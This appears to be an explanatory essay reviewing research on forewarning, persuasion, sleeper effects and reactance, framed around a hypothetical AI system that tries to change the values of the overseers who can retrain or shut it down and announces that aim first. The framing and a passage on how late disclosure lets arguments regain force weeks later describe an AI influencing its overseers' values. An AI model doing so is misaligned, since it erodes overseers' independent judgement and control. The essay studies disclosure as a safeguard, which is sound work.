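# Announcing an Intent to Persuade: What Research on Forewarning, Inoculation and Persuasion Knowledge Shows

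## What does it mean to announce an intent to persuade?

Forewarning means telling people, before a message reaches them, that it is coming or that its author wants to change their minds. Social psychologists have run experiments on it since the early 1960s. Two related lines of research developed alongside this work. Inoculation theory deals with how people can build defences for a belief before anyone attacks it, and research on persuasion knowledge deals with how consumers view people who want to sell them things. For decades the persuader in these studies was a person or a text that a person had written, but in some of the newest experiments it is a chatbot.

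Suppose an AI system aims to change the values of the people who oversee it, the engineers and officials who decide what it may do and can retrain it or switch it off. For example, it might try to convince them that they give too little weight to animal suffering. Before making any argument, it tells them that it intends to change what they care about. This announcement could protect the overseers by giving them a chance to prepare to resist, but whether they do so is an empirical question. It is also unclear whether resistance is desirable, because overseers who reject everything the system argues will reject its good arguments along with its bad ones.

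### Attitudes, persuasion and warnings

Experiments in this field mostly measure attitudes rather than values. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, define an attitude as a person's general evaluation of a target, such as a political candidate, a workplace policy or a painting. This evaluation is an overall verdict, whatever mixture of beliefs, feelings and memories lies behind it. In a typical study, students rate how far they favour a rise in tuition fees or a new compulsory exam. Values are broader, and attitudes that people have tied to their values are harder to change. Kenrick, Neuberg and Cialdini (2005), in *Attitudes and Persuasion*, call such attitudes embedded because a person who gave one up would have to revise other parts of the self as well. It therefore takes some care to apply a finding about exam policy to an overseer's values.

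*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines persuasion as any change in attitudes that results from exposure to a communication. Kenrick and colleagues add that the change must be private. In their example, an employee hears a supervisor praise a political candidate and then signs a petition for that candidate. If the employee only wants the supervisor's approval, the supervisor has not persuaded them.

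A forewarning can include the speaker's intent, the topic of the message, or the position it will take. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, recorded which of these each warning gave in their two meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) of forewarning experiments. A warning of intent tells listeners that the speaker means to persuade them, as in Wood and Quinn's sample wording, "This message is designed to induce you to change your attitudes". A warning of topic and position tells them what the message will be about and which side it will take, for instance that a speaker will argue for higher tuition fees. Many warnings do both. An AI system that announced only "I am going to try to change your values" would be giving a warning of intent. If it added that it would argue for counting animal suffering equally with human suffering, it would also be giving the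 topic and position.

The distinction matters because someone who knows the topic and the speaker's position can start collecting objections, while someone who knows only that a persuasion attempt is coming can decide to be on guard but has nothing specific to rehearse. In *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence*, Hass and Grady (1975) warned some participants ten minutes before a message and others just before it began. They also varied whether the warning gave the speaker's persuasive intent, the topic and position, or the topic alone. A warning of intent reduced persuasion with or without the delay, but a warning of topic and position reduced it only with the delay. That is roughly what one would expect if a warning of topic and position works by giving people time to prepare and a warning of intent works without preparation.

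Neither kind of warning contains arguments, which distinguishes forewarning from inoculation. William McGuire, who developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s, took the idea from vaccines. According to *Resistance to Persuasion* (Albarracín and Karan, 2022), people first encounter a weak attack on something they believe, along with material supporting that belief, so that they have counterarguments ready when the full attack comes. Wood and Quinn excluded inoculation studies from their synthesis because the first message in such a study gives people information about the issue, so its effect is more than the effect of a warning.

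Marian Friestad and Peter Wright, who worked in consumer research, proposed the persuasion knowledge model in 1994. The model covers people's beliefs about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to respond to them. On this view, announcing an intent to persuade gives listeners a reason to apply beliefs they already hold about salespeople, campaigns and, by now, chatbots.

### Resist, scrutinise or comply

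A warned listener might respond in any of three ways. They might resist, which here means moving less towards the message than an unwarned listener would. They might scrutinise the arguments, considering them more carefully and judging the message by their quality. Or they might comply, shifting towards the speaker's position regardless of the arguments' quality, perhaps before hearing any.

The elaboration likelihood model, Petty and Cacioppo's theory of persuasion, helps to distinguish scrutiny, resistance and compliance. "Elaboration" means careful thinking about the arguments in a message. When people have the motivation and the ability to do it, they judge the message mostly on its merits. When they lack either, they rely on simple cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert. Petty and Cacioppo say that a forewarning of persuasive intent can separately affect how hard people think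 about a message and which side their thinking favors. A warned listener may think harder and remain fairly objective, which is scrutiny, or think harder only to find faults, which is an effortful form of resistance. Compliance needs hardly any thought, and an expert's announcement that a strong case is coming may be enough to produce it.

An experimenter can tell a careful listener from a hostile one by varying the quality of the arguments. Measuring effort or counting written objections cannot separate them, since both listeners may write down many objections. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, varied argument quality in a study that did not involve warnings. Undergraduates saw a magazine advertisement with either strong or weak arguments for a product, endorsed by either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. Argument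 quality made a larger difference to the attitudes of students with high involvement, for whom the product mattered more, while the endorser made a larger difference to those of students with low involvement. The gap in attitudes between the strong-argument and weak-argument groups thus measures scrutiny, and experimenters can use it with warned listeners too.

Resistance should lower agreement with both strong and weak arguments. Scrutiny should lower agreement only with weak arguments, and might raise it for strong ones, since careful readers notice more of their merits. Compliance should raise agreement with both kinds.

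Agreement on a questionnaire can mean different things, so compliance needs one further check. The psychologist Herbert Kelman, whose scheme Tormala and Rucker summarise, used the word more narrowly, for going along to win favour or avoid punishment. He distinguished it from going along to maintain a relationship, and from internalisation, where people act on a view because it fits their own values. Internalised behaviour should continue when nobody is watching. An overseer who accepts an AI system's moral argument because the meeting has run late has complied in Kelman's sense, but their values may not have changed.

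### What to compare with what

In a hypothetical experiment, people rate a policy from 0 (fully against) to 100 (fully in favour). They are randomly assigned to three groups, so the groups should start out alike on average. The first group hears nothing and gives an average rating of 50. The second hears a message in favour of the policy but gets no warning, and averages 60. The third gets a warning and then the same message, and averages 56.

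The warned listeners ended at 56 and the unwarned ones at 60, so the warning produced resistance by removing four of the ten points that the message would otherwise have gained. But people who heard nothing were at 50, so the message still persuaded the warned listeners. It is easy to slide from "the warning worked" to "the warning protected them". Wood and Quinn treat the comparison with unwarned listeners as their main one because it isolates what the warning adds, while the comparison with people who heard nothing mixes the warning's effect with the message's. The second comparison is still somewhat useful for an overseer, since it shows whether the person's values moved at all. An overseer in real life also never sees the 60, because he or she has been warned and has no unwarned twin for comparison.

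Different studies use different scales, so researchers convert such gaps into a standardised effect, written d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their group's average. If it is 20 points in the invented experiment, the effect of the warning is d = (56 − 60) ÷ 20 = −0.2, and the effect of the warning and message together, compared with hearing nothing, is d = (56 − 50) ÷ 20 = +0.3. With a standard deviation of 10, the same four-point difference between warned and unwarned people would give d = −0.4. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of −0.2 puts the average warned person at about the 42nd percentile of the unwarned group, although the two groups' ratings still overlap almost entirely.

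Wood and Quinn give d a plus sign for movement towards the message and a minus sign for movement away from it. A minus sign in the comparison between warned and unwarned listeners does not imply that anyone became more hostile to the policy. In the example, the warned group gained less, but nobody need have fallen below 50. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive aim and instructions cut the chatbot's effect by 6.77 points on a 0–100 scale, or roughly half. They report this as d = 0.25, which is −0.25 in the sign convention used here. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 27 points.

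We can't tell from the averages of 60 and 56 whether the warned listeners were resisting the message or scrutinising it. To find out, the experimenter has to test a strong version of the message and a weak one. The figures below are again invented, and the people who heard no message still average 50.

| Group | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 65 | 55 | 60 |
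| Warning, if listeners resist | 61 | 51 | 56 |
| Warning, if listeners scrutinise | 65 | 47 | 56 |
| Warning, if listeners comply | 70 | 60 | 65 |

Resistance and scrutiny give the same average of 56, but the gap between the columns stays at 10 points when people resist and grows to 18 when they scrutinise. (The 47 lies below 50 because people who look closely at a bad argument sometimes count it against the cause.) An experiment with a single message of middling quality could not distinguish the two, however many participants it had. For anyone who hopes that disclosure will improve oversight, this difference matters most, because listeners who scrutinise can still learn from the AI system, whereas listeners who resist become harder to persuade in general, even when the system is right.

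The result also depends on when the experimenter asks for opinions, which can be after the message, as in the example so far, or between the warning and the message. Opinions given before the message show the effect of merely expecting an argument. If warned people already average 53 at that point, against 50 for people who have had no warning, they have shifted by three points without hearing a reason, a pattern that researchers call preemptive agreement. Wood and Quinn analysed the two timings separately and found that, on average, warned people were closer to the speaker's position than unwarned people before the message but further from it afterwards. The timing of the starting measurement matters too. Someone who goes from 50 to 53 on hearing the warning and ends at 56 has moved six points, but a study that began measuring after the warning would record three.

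The main analyses in Wood and Quinn's collection are also limited to messages that argued against what participants already thought, and the warnings came no more than fifteen minutes before the message. An AI system trying to change its overseers' values fits the first condition, but it fits the second less well because it might announce its aim once and then keep talking to them for months.

Outside this specialised literature, attitude researchers usually hid their aim from participants. They presented the persuasive message under a cover story, partly, as Wood and Quinn note, to maximise attitude change. They assumed that a warning would undermine persuasion. The practice continues in research on AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, for example, instructed their chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that this was its goal. Much of what psychologists know about persuasion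 therefore comes from studies that concealed the attempt from participants, and estimates from such studies may be a poor guide to what happens when a persuader announces it.

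## Does a warning make people resist, and does it last?

Most experiments have found that people who are warned before a message are persuaded less by it than people who aren't warned. It is much less clear whether the effect lasts, because researchers rarely tested participants again days or weeks later.

### Two experiments on teenage drivers

In *The effectiveness of unanticipated persuasive communications* (1961), Allyn and Festinger reported one of the earliest experiments on forewarning. High school students heard a speaker argue for a tough policy towards young drivers. Beforehand, the experimenters told one group the speaker's view and asked the other group to judge the speaker's personality. Allyn and Festinger based their prediction on Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find conflicting views unpleasant and look for a way to end the conflict. They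 expected teenagers who knew that an attack on teenage drivers was coming to reject what the speaker said, because that was the easiest way to end it.

The students who knew the speaker's view changed their opinions less. Wood and Quinn later calculated the difference as d = −0.51, from 41 warned and 46 unwarned students. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.93 to −0.08, so the data roughly fit anything from a large effect to almost none. Part of the difference could also be due to the unwarned students' task of judging a personality, which may have drawn their attention away from the arguments and from possible objections to them.

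Freedman and Sears (1965) also studied high school students. Their speaker argued for limits on teenage driving, and they varied how long before the talk they warned students. Wood and Quinn calculated that students warned immediately before the talk ended slightly closer to the speaker's position than students who heard no talk (d = 0.16). The difference was smaller (d = 0.09) for students who were warned some minutes earlier and filled in a short questionnaire in between. Both confidence intervals include zero, so the talk had little measurable effect on warned students. These figures don't include students who heard the talk without a warning, so they can't show how much the warning contributed.

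The comparison between early and late warnings is more informative. Wood and Quinn combined it with the same comparison from two other experiments, in which the speaker wanted higher bus and subway fares or a compulsory final exam. People warned two to ten minutes ahead ended up further from the speaker's position than people warned at the last moment (d = −0.34). A few minutes to prepare seem to help people resist, at least when the topic matters to them.

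### The pooled results

In 1998 Benoit combined 12 studies that measured opinions after the message. According to Wood and Quinn's summary of this work, the average correlation between receiving a warning and resisting the message was about 0.18, which is a standardised effect of roughly 0.37 if the groups are equal in size. Benoit found much the same resistance whatever the other features of the study, including how long after the warning the message came.

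Five years later, Wood and Quinn published their own synthesis of after-message opinions, using a larger set of 17 comparisons between warned and unwarned people who heard the same message. The comparisons included about 1,600 participants in total. The average effect was d = −0.38, with an interval from −0.48 to −0.28. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average warned listener was at about the 35th percentile of the unwarned group.

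Wood and Quinn state that 94% of the effects pointed towards resistance, which is hard to reconcile with their own list of studies. In that list, 14 of the 17 effects (82%) are below zero, one is exactly zero and two are above it, at 0.03 and 0.32. The general direction is clear, but their description of the pattern, "almost uniformly", is a little strong.

Seven studies also allowed a comparison between warned listeners and people who had heard neither a warning nor a message. The warned listeners ended closer to the speaker's position, by d = 0.21, so the warnings weakened the messages without cancelling them.

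This second result is less certain than the first. Its interval of 0.06 to 0.37 comes from a fixed-effects model, which supports conclusions only about the studies in the collection. Generalising to new settings requires a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies. That model gives an estimate of 0.23, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.61, which includes zero. The seven effects range from −0.81 to 0.85. In two of the seven, both from a 1971 report by Dean and colleagues, warned listeners ended further from the speaker's position than people who had heard nothing. For the comparison with unwarned listeners, the random-effects model gives −0.42, with an interval from −0.63 to −0.22, which excludes zero.

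The two averages can't be combined to estimate how much of a message's effect a warning removes, because only five studies contributed to both. Warned listeners ended 0.21 above people who heard nothing and 0.38 below unwarned listeners. If both figures came from the same studies, the message would have moved unwarned listeners by 0.59, and the warning would have removed nearly two thirds of that effect. But 12 of the 17 studies that compared warned with unwarned listeners had no group that heard nothing, and their messages may have been much stronger or much weaker than those in the other set.

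The subtraction makes more sense within a single study, if the same warned group appears in both comparisons. In the experiment by Hass and Grady, warned listeners ended 0.41 below unwarned ones and 0.78 above people who heard nothing, so the warning removed about a third of the message's effect. In an experiment by Fukada (1986), the corresponding differences were 0.54 and 0.85, so the warning removed about two fifths. In Hollander's 1974 study of attitudes to joining the Peace Corps, the warned students moved further towards the message than the unwarned ones, so the warning did not reduce the effect at all. These are rough calculations on small groups, but they suggest that "two thirds" is too high for a typical case and that no single fraction fits every case.

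### How good is this evidence?

The studies had only 95 participants on average. If the true effect is −0.38, a study of that size has slightly less than a 50% chance of producing a statistically significant result, so we should expect some apparent failures even if warnings always work equally well. Eight of the 17 confidence intervals are clearly below zero, which is close to the number we would expect.

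Chance does not account for all the variation, though. The largest effects, −1.50 and −1.57, come from two experiments that Chen and colleagues published in 1992, with 40 and 80 participants. When Wood and Quinn excluded these two and Hollander's positive result, the remaining 14 studies averaged −0.34 and varied no more than sampling error would produce, so the overall finding does not depend on the outliers. Much of the spread seems to reflect how much the topic affected participants' own lives.

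Many participants were high school or college students, and the messages were about topics such as university exams, driving rules and annual X-rays for tuberculosis. Albarracín and Karan note that attitudes last longer when people are certain of them and know a lot about the subject. People who oversee an AI system presumably have firmer views about their work than students have about X-rays, and might resist more with or without a warning. For such people, these experiments are probably a better guide to the direction of a warning's effect than to its size.

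Later studies found more resistance than earlier ones. Wood and Quinn estimate that the effect became more negative by about 0.015 a year, or 0.45 over three decades. They note a similar trend in conformity experiments, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing others give wrong answers. People may have become harder to influence. But the estimate is based on only 17 studies and is barely distinguishable from zero, and the two huge effects from 1992 come near the end of the period, so it would be unwise to assume the trend has continued to the present.

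Researchers may leave disappointing results unpublished, which can bias a review of small studies. Wood and Quinn searched for dissertations as well as journal articles and found no significant difference between published and unpublished reports. This is partly reassuring, but the comparison covers only the unpublished reports they found, and with so few studies it could easily miss a moderate difference. They also had to drop a few studies that gave too little information to calculate an effect.

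The most recent experiment in the main comparison dates from 1996. Researchers have since adopted larger samples and begun registering their predictions in advance. A new study that did both, with a human speaker and both control groups, would add more than another reanalysis of the same 17 results. The large experiments of the last two years used chatbots as persuaders. In their 2022 review, Albarracín and Karan still list as open questions how often people resist persuasion at all and which combinations of techniques reliably make them resist.

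The older evidence indicates that a warning shortly before a message usually reduces its effect by a small to moderate amount, though the message often still has some effect. I would be surprised if this were wrong for human speakers, but the exact size of the reduction is uncertain.

### Warnings that come after the message

Wood and Quinn included only warnings that came before the message. Kiesler and Kiesler (1964), for example, gave readers a written warning of the intent to persuade immediately before an expert's message. The 45 warned participants ended up agreeing with the message much less than the 53 unwarned ones (d = −0.61), a larger difference than in most of the other studies.

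A persuader might instead reveal the aim at the end, or listeners might discover it themselves. A late warning might provoke less resistance. Albarracín and Karan cite a 2006 study by Silvia in which a threat to people's freedom to make up their own minds mattered more at the beginning of a message than at the end. Listeners who learn of the aim only afterwards have also had no chance to object during the message, and would have to go back over arguments they have already taken in.

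Research on the sleeper effect shows that late notices can still work at first. In these studies, people receive a persuasive message and a discounting cue, which is information that gives them a reason to distrust the message, such as an unreliable source or a note saying that the conclusion is false. In a sleeper effect, the cue initially cancels out the message, so people's opinions hardly move. Weeks later, they remember the arguments but no longer connect them with the reason for distrust, and their opinions shift towards the message.

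The idea comes from research on American soldiers in the Second World War. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield compared soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film with soldiers who had not, and found a bigger difference in opinion after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland first supposed that the viewers had forgotten who made the film. But in later experiments people could still name the untrustworthy source when asked, so he and Weiss proposed in 1951 that the source stops coming to mind when people think about the topic.

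Other researchers had trouble reproducing the sleeper effect, and some reviewers in the 1970s recommended giving up on it. Kumkale and Albarracín, in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), combined 72 sets of data from 24 reports to find out when it occurs. The first follow-up came an average of 18 days after the message. Over that time, people who had received a discounting cue moved towards the message by d = 0.08, but people who had received no message moved in the same direction by the same amount, so on average there was no real delayed persuasion. Trusted messages became less persuasive over the same period (d = −0.21), while distrusted ones did not.

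The average does not show the large difference between cues given before the message and those given after it. The table shows how much opinion changed between the first and the later measurement, with a plus sign for movement towards the message.

| Listeners | Cue before the message | Cue after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Heard the message once | 0.00 | +0.11 |
| Heard it more than once | −0.06 | +0.24 |
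| Knew little or a moderate amount about the topic | −0.06 | +0.05 |
| Knew a lot about the topic | +0.02 | +0.25 |

None of the changes in the "before" column is distinguishable from zero. In the "after" column, the two changes of about a quarter of a standard deviation are distinguishable from zero, and Kumkale and Albarracín found a similar change (0.26) when the topic had important consequences for the listeners. So the delayed rise appeared among people who were able and motivated to think about the arguments and then received a reason to dismiss them.

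In the last of the 17 experiments in their 1988 report, Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues had participants read an argument against a four-day working week, with a note either before or after it. The note disowned the argument and included wording meant to provoke resistance. Immediately afterwards, participants who got the note last had the same average opinion as people who had read nothing. By the later measurement, they had moved towards the message by 0.23 if it was short and 0.30 if it was long, and only about 8% of them recalled the note. For participants who saw the note first, the change was −0.08.

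Pratkanis and colleagues explain this by differential decay: the message and the cue act like two opposing messages, and the influence of whichever comes second fades faster. If the cue comes second, the arguments outlast it. Petty and Cacioppo instead point to how people read the message. Someone who already distrusts the source may pay little attention to the arguments or read them with suspicion, and so form no favourable impression that could emerge weeks later. Both accounts predict that an early warning is safer than a late one.

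In these studies, the typical group that received a discounting cue had 27 members, too few to detect an effect of 0.2 reliably, although Kumkale and Albarracín found no sign of publication bias. Notes that disowned a message produced a delayed rise of 0.22, but revealing at the end that the source was unreliable produced a rise of only 0.09, which could be chance. An announcement of intent differs from both cues because a speaker who openly wants to change people's minds may still be reliable and right. Listeners have less reason to reject the arguments at first, so any delayed rise may be smaller.

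### Does the resistance last?

The absence of a delayed rise in persuasion after an early cue does not prove that a warning's effect persists. Wood and Quinn's −0.38 is the difference between warned and unwarned people, and it could shrink because warned people drift towards the message or because unwarned people drift back to their old opinions. In Kumkale and Albarracín's data, persuasion had fallen by 0.11 at the later measurement among people who heard a message without any cue. If warned people's opinions stayed the same, a similar decline among unwarned people would shrink the warning's measured effect, even though nobody had become easier to persuade.

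There is little direct evidence on whether the effect of a warning lasts. Dean (1974) measured opinions about X-rays again two weeks after the message, but Wood and Quinn left these results out of their synthesis because no other study with usable data had measured opinions after such a long delay. Their average does include an immediate effect of −0.40, which they calculated for Holt and Watts (1973). Kumkale and Albarracín had to exclude that report, and another by the same researchers from 1979, because neither included enough statistics to calculate the change over time, so neither synthesis has a figure for how the 1973 effect changed.

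If an AI system discloses its intent to persuade only once, doing so after the arguments looks worse than doing so before them. Overseers might discount the arguments on the day but find them persuasive a month later, when the disclosure no longer comes to mind. Overseers also resemble the people in whom Kumkale and Albarracín found this delayed rise in persuasion, because they know the subject, care about the outcome, and may hear the same argument many times.

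A disclosure at the start avoids that problem, but the warnings in Wood and Quinn's collection came shortly before a single message. If the announcement comes in January and the argument in June, the overseers may have stopped thinking about the announcement by then, or new colleagues may never have heard it. Neither body of research tested anything like this.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the disclosure before each new attempt and again when the overseers are about to make a decision. An experiment by Kelman and Hovland (1953) slightly supports the reminder before a decision. When they reminded people of an untrustworthy source just before the later measurement, agreement with the message had fallen by 0.21 since the first measurement, whereas without the reminder it had risen by 0.11. Neither change is distinguishable from zero on its own, so this is weak evidence at best. Still, a reminder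 takes little effort and does not depend on anyone remembering an announcement made months earlier.

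## Why do warned people resist?

A reminder can only renew the effect of an earlier warning if it triggers the same reaction in the listener, and psychologists disagree about what that reaction is. Some think people resist because they resent the pressure, while others think the warning prompts them to look for objections. Looking for objections requires time to prepare and knowledge of the subject, but resentment requires neither, so experimenters can try to distinguish the two explanations.

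### Resentment or counterarguing

Jack Brehm set out the theory of reactance in 1966. Reactance is the motive to restore a freedom, such as the freedom to hold an opinion, when it seems threatened. Knowles and Linn (2004) explain in *Resistance and Persuasion* that reactance is stronger when the freedom is important to the person, and when the pressure is arbitrary, blatant or demanding rather than subtle and legitimate. An experimenter who announces that a tape is meant to change people's minds makes the pressure fairly blatant. Listeners can restore their freedom by keeping their opinions, whatever the tape is about.

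The rival account is that a warning biases people's thinking. It gives them a reason to defend their opinion, so they recall facts that support it and think of objections to the other side (counterarguing). This takes effort, and in the terms of *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, a distracting task can remove the ability to do it even when motivation is high. People who know only the speaker's intent also can't start until they hear the arguments.

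| What the experimenter changes | If reactance causes resistance | If biased thinking causes it |
|---|---|---|
| The warning gives the speaker's intent instead of the topic and position | More resistance | Similar resistance once the message has arrived |
| People have a few minutes before the message | Little difference | More resistance, if they know the topic and care about it |
| A task occupies people before the message | Little difference | Less resistance, especially if they knew the topic |
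| The topic matters to people personally | More resistance | More resistance |

The last row fits both accounts. People who care about a topic have more reason to defend their view of it, and their freedom to hold that view also matters more to them. Wood and Quinn acknowledge this overlap. The type of warning and the effect of distraction are more useful for telling the accounts apart.

### What people do with the time before a message

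Hass and Grady told some participants that they would hear a tape "designed to change your mind", and told others that the tape would call for a higher New York subway fare. The warning of intent increased resistance with or without a ten-minute delay, while the warning of topic and position did so only with the delay. Another group, told only the topic, also resisted more after a delay. Reactance does not easily explain this, because nobody had told this group that the speaker disagreed with them. Biased thinking fits the result quite well, since people can go over their reasons for opposing a fare rise without knowing which side the speaker will take.

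It is less clear why a warning of intent works immediately. Hass and Grady suggested that the two kinds of warning might work through different mechanisms, and reactance is an obvious candidate for the warning of intent, since it needs no preparation. But participants could also have been counterarguing while the tape played. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers needed some record of what people were thinking.

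Richard Petty and John Cacioppo collected such records in two experiments published in 1977. They warned college students of the topic and position of a message the students would dislike. In the first experiment, the message called for compulsory comprehensive exams in the final year. The students listed their thoughts while they waited, coming up with objections to the proposal and support for their own view before they heard any arguments.

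Wood and Quinn calculated that these warned students ended up further from the speaker's position than people who got neither a warning nor a message, by 0.74 in the first experiment and 0.75 in the second. In the seven experiments that made the same comparison without asking listeners for their thoughts, warned listeners moved slightly towards the speaker's position on average.

These figures do not show how much of the effect came from the warning, because the experimenters also asked the students to write down their thoughts. Outside a laboratory, most warned people are not asked to do this. Wood and Quinn found one more experiment of this kind, by Hass and Linder (1972), in which the difference between warned and unwarned listeners was only −0.16, with 14 people in each group. The average for all three was −0.64, compared with −0.38 in the main collection, and this difference could be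 due to chance (p = 0.11). However, the comparison probably understates the effect of listing thoughts, because Petty and Cacioppo's warned students agreed far less with the message's position than people who had heard nothing, and the gap would presumably have been even larger if they had been compared with unwarned students whom the message had persuaded.

Petty and Cacioppo (1979) tested a warning of intent with no delay. The message supported a new university policy, and they told some students that it would take effect soon and others that it would take effect years later. This varied the students' involvement, meaning how much the topic affected outcomes that mattered to them in the near future. Among students told the policy would take effect soon, the difference between warned and unwarned listeners was −1.32, with about 20 people in each group. Among those told it would take effect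 years later, the difference was −0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The warned students also counterargued during the message. This may explain why a warning of intent worked immediately in Hass and Grady's study, since people don't need time beforehand if they can object as they listen. This finding doesn't rule out reactance, because students might resent pressure more when the policy will affect them, and that resentment might make them look for objections.

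### Involvement and distraction

Six experiments in Wood and Quinn's collection compared how a warning affected people with high and low involvement. The figures below are differences between warned and unwarned listeners.

| Experiment | High involvement | Low involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Allyn and Festinger (1961) | −0.90 | −0.23 |
| Apsler and Sears (1968) | −0.17 | +1.13 |
| Dean and colleagues (1971) | −0.23 | −0.62 |
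| Petty and Cacioppo (1979) | −1.32 | −0.17 |
| Chen and colleagues (1992), first experiment | −2.31 | −0.03 |
| Chen and colleagues (1992), second experiment | −2.70 | +0.26 |
| Wood and Quinn's average | −0.92 | −0.01 |

In five of the six experiments, warned people with high involvement resisted more. The exception, by Dean and colleagues, used the election of a disliked politician as the high-involvement topic and annual X-rays as the low-involvement topic, so its result could reflect some other difference between the topics. Allyn and Festinger grouped students by how relevant they said the issue was to them, and those groups may have differed in other ways too. The other four experiments had a cleaner design because they varied only the date a university policy would take effect.

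The two experiments by Chen and colleagues are outliers here, as they were in the main comparison. Without them, the precision-weighted averages of the remaining four experiments are about −0.60 for high involvement and −0.06 for low involvement. This difference is smaller than the one across all six, but still larger than chance would readily produce, at least for these four experiments.

Warnings probably have a small effect even when people have little at stake. Wood and Quinn also looked at experiments that had not varied involvement, and classified each one by how involving its topic was. In the seven with less involving topics, warned people still resisted (d = −0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.08). The average in the two with highly involving topics was −0.37, which was not reliably different. Comparisons within experiments are better evidence than this one that involvement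 matters.

Distraction gives clearer evidence for biased thinking. In two experiments by Chen and colleagues and one by Romero and colleagues (1996), some warned participants worked on filler tasks before the message, which left them little chance to prepare objections, while others had no such task. With the filler task, the difference between warned and unwarned listeners changed from −1.50 to +0.56 in Chen's first experiment, from −1.57 to +0.12 in the second, and from −0.69 to +0.06 in Romero's. The average difference with distraction was +0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero.

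The distracted participants had received a warning too. If the warning had made them determined to keep their opinion regardless of the arguments, a few minutes of puzzles should not have removed that determination completely. It is much more plausible that the puzzles stopped them from preparing objections.

All three experiments warned people of the topic and position, though, and reactance theory applies most directly to warnings of intent. The experiments show that people need to think to benefit from learning the topic and position in advance, but they don't show that a warning of intent fails when people are busy.

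Wood and Quinn also averaged three experiments in which participants heard the message five to ten minutes after the warning and spent a minute or two of that delay filling in a questionnaire. The average effect was close to zero (d = 0.05), which they took as further evidence that distraction prevents resistance. I would put little weight on this average, because the individual results varied widely (−0.76 for Hass and Grady, +0.09 for Freedman and Sears, and +0.41 for Apsler and Sears) and such a short questionnaire leaves several minutes free for thinking.

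The extra resistance after a delay, described earlier, came from three experiments on topics that mattered to the participants. Across the wider collection, experiments with a delay did not show more resistance than experiments without one. Wood and Quinn infer that a delay gives people the opportunity but not the motivation to think of objections, so it increases resistance only in those who already care about the topic. This inference is reasonable, but it comes from comparing separate sets of experiments, which may differ in other ways.

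### Does a warning of intent provoke more resistance?

If reactance were the main cause, an open declaration that the speaker means to persuade should provoke more resistance than a neutral description of the message. In an earlier review, Cialdini and Petty (1981) had concluded that warnings of intent usually produce resistance, while warnings of topic and position can lead to resistance or agreement. Wood and Quinn found almost no difference in opinions measured after the message:

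| What the warning gave | Number of experiments | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Intent only | 5 | −0.45 |
| Topic and position | 7 | −0.42 |
| Intent, topic and position | 3 | −0.39 |

People warned of the speaker's intent to persuade, as well as the topic and position, did not seem to resist more than people told only the topic and position. Wood and Quinn treat this as evidence against reactance and for biased thinking, in which either kind of warning can make people critical of the message when it arrives. Opinions measured before the message don't support reactance theory either, because warnings that mentioned an intent to persuade did not push people away from the speaker's position.

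The similarity between the first two rows depends on the two experiments by Chen and colleagues in the second row. Without them, the average for topic and position shrinks to about −0.23, roughly half the −0.45 for intent alone. That difference could still be chance, but it is in the direction reactance theory predicts. The experiments also differed in other ways. For example, those that warned of intent more often described the coming message as highly persuasive, and Dean or his colleagues ran all three experiments that combined intent with topic and position.

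The results by type of warning support the biased-thinking explanation less strongly than the distraction experiments do. Resistance probably does not depend on an explicit statement of intent, though, since people who were told only the topic and position also resisted.

### Measuring threat and irritation

Most of these experiments measured opinions but not the feelings behind them. Hiromi Fukada measured both in *Forewarning effects in fear-arousing communications* (1983), an experiment on messages meant to frighten people. It compared seven warnings, which announced the topic and position, the intent to persuade and the intent to frighten, alone and in combination. Warnings of persuasive intent tended to produce reactance, while warnings of topic and position tended to produce defensive avoidance, a wish to keep away from the threatening material.

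But most of the warnings did not clearly reduce persuasion. The exception was a warning that the speaker meant both to persuade and to frighten people, and it reduced persuasion only when the message was highly frightening. Feeling some reactance was evidently not enough to make people resist.

In Fukada's 1986 experiment with 93 college students, the warning again revealed an intent to persuade and to frighten. According to Wood and Quinn, the warned students were more concerned before the message that someone was manipulating their opinions, and they then resisted the message. Fukada's analysis indicated that counterarguing during the message directly caused the resistance, and that reactance before the message contributed indirectly. Reactance and biased thinking could thus be stages of one process, in which people feel pressured and then look for reasons not to be persuaded.

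Jacks and Devine (2000) found a larger role for emotion. They compared people who considered their attitude on the topic important with people who did not. They warned some participants of the message's topic and position, and presented the message either immediately or after two minutes. People with important attitudes resisted strongly with or without a warning, and reported more negative thoughts and irritation than the others. Among people with less important attitudes, those who had both a warning and the two-minute delay resisted most. A path analysis, which uses correlations between measurements to estimate how one leads to another, suggested that irritation explained most of this resistance and negative thoughts explained some of it.

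This result doesn't fit the simple version of either account well. Counterarguing alone doesn't explain why irritation accounted for more of the resistance than negative thoughts did. Reactance doesn't easily explain why people became irritated after a warning that did not mention persuasion, or why they needed two minutes to do so. Perhaps they grew annoyed as they spent those minutes thinking about the speaker's position. A path analysis can't show whether the irritation or the objections came first, because someone who has just thought of several good objections may find the speaker irritating for that reason.

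Jacks and Devine's results also differ from Wood and Quinn's on who benefits from a warning. In most of the six experiments on involvement, warnings had more effect on people with more at stake, but in Jacks and Devine's experiment, the warning helped the people who cared less. This may be because caring about an issue differs from having a stake in the outcome. Students who have just learned that a new exam will affect them have a strong reason to object but may have no arguments ready, so a warning can help them prepare. People who have cared about an issue for years may already know their objections and raise them without a warning. This explanation is only a guess, because no experiment described here varied the importance of the attitude and the stake separately.

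### Why reactance remains an open question

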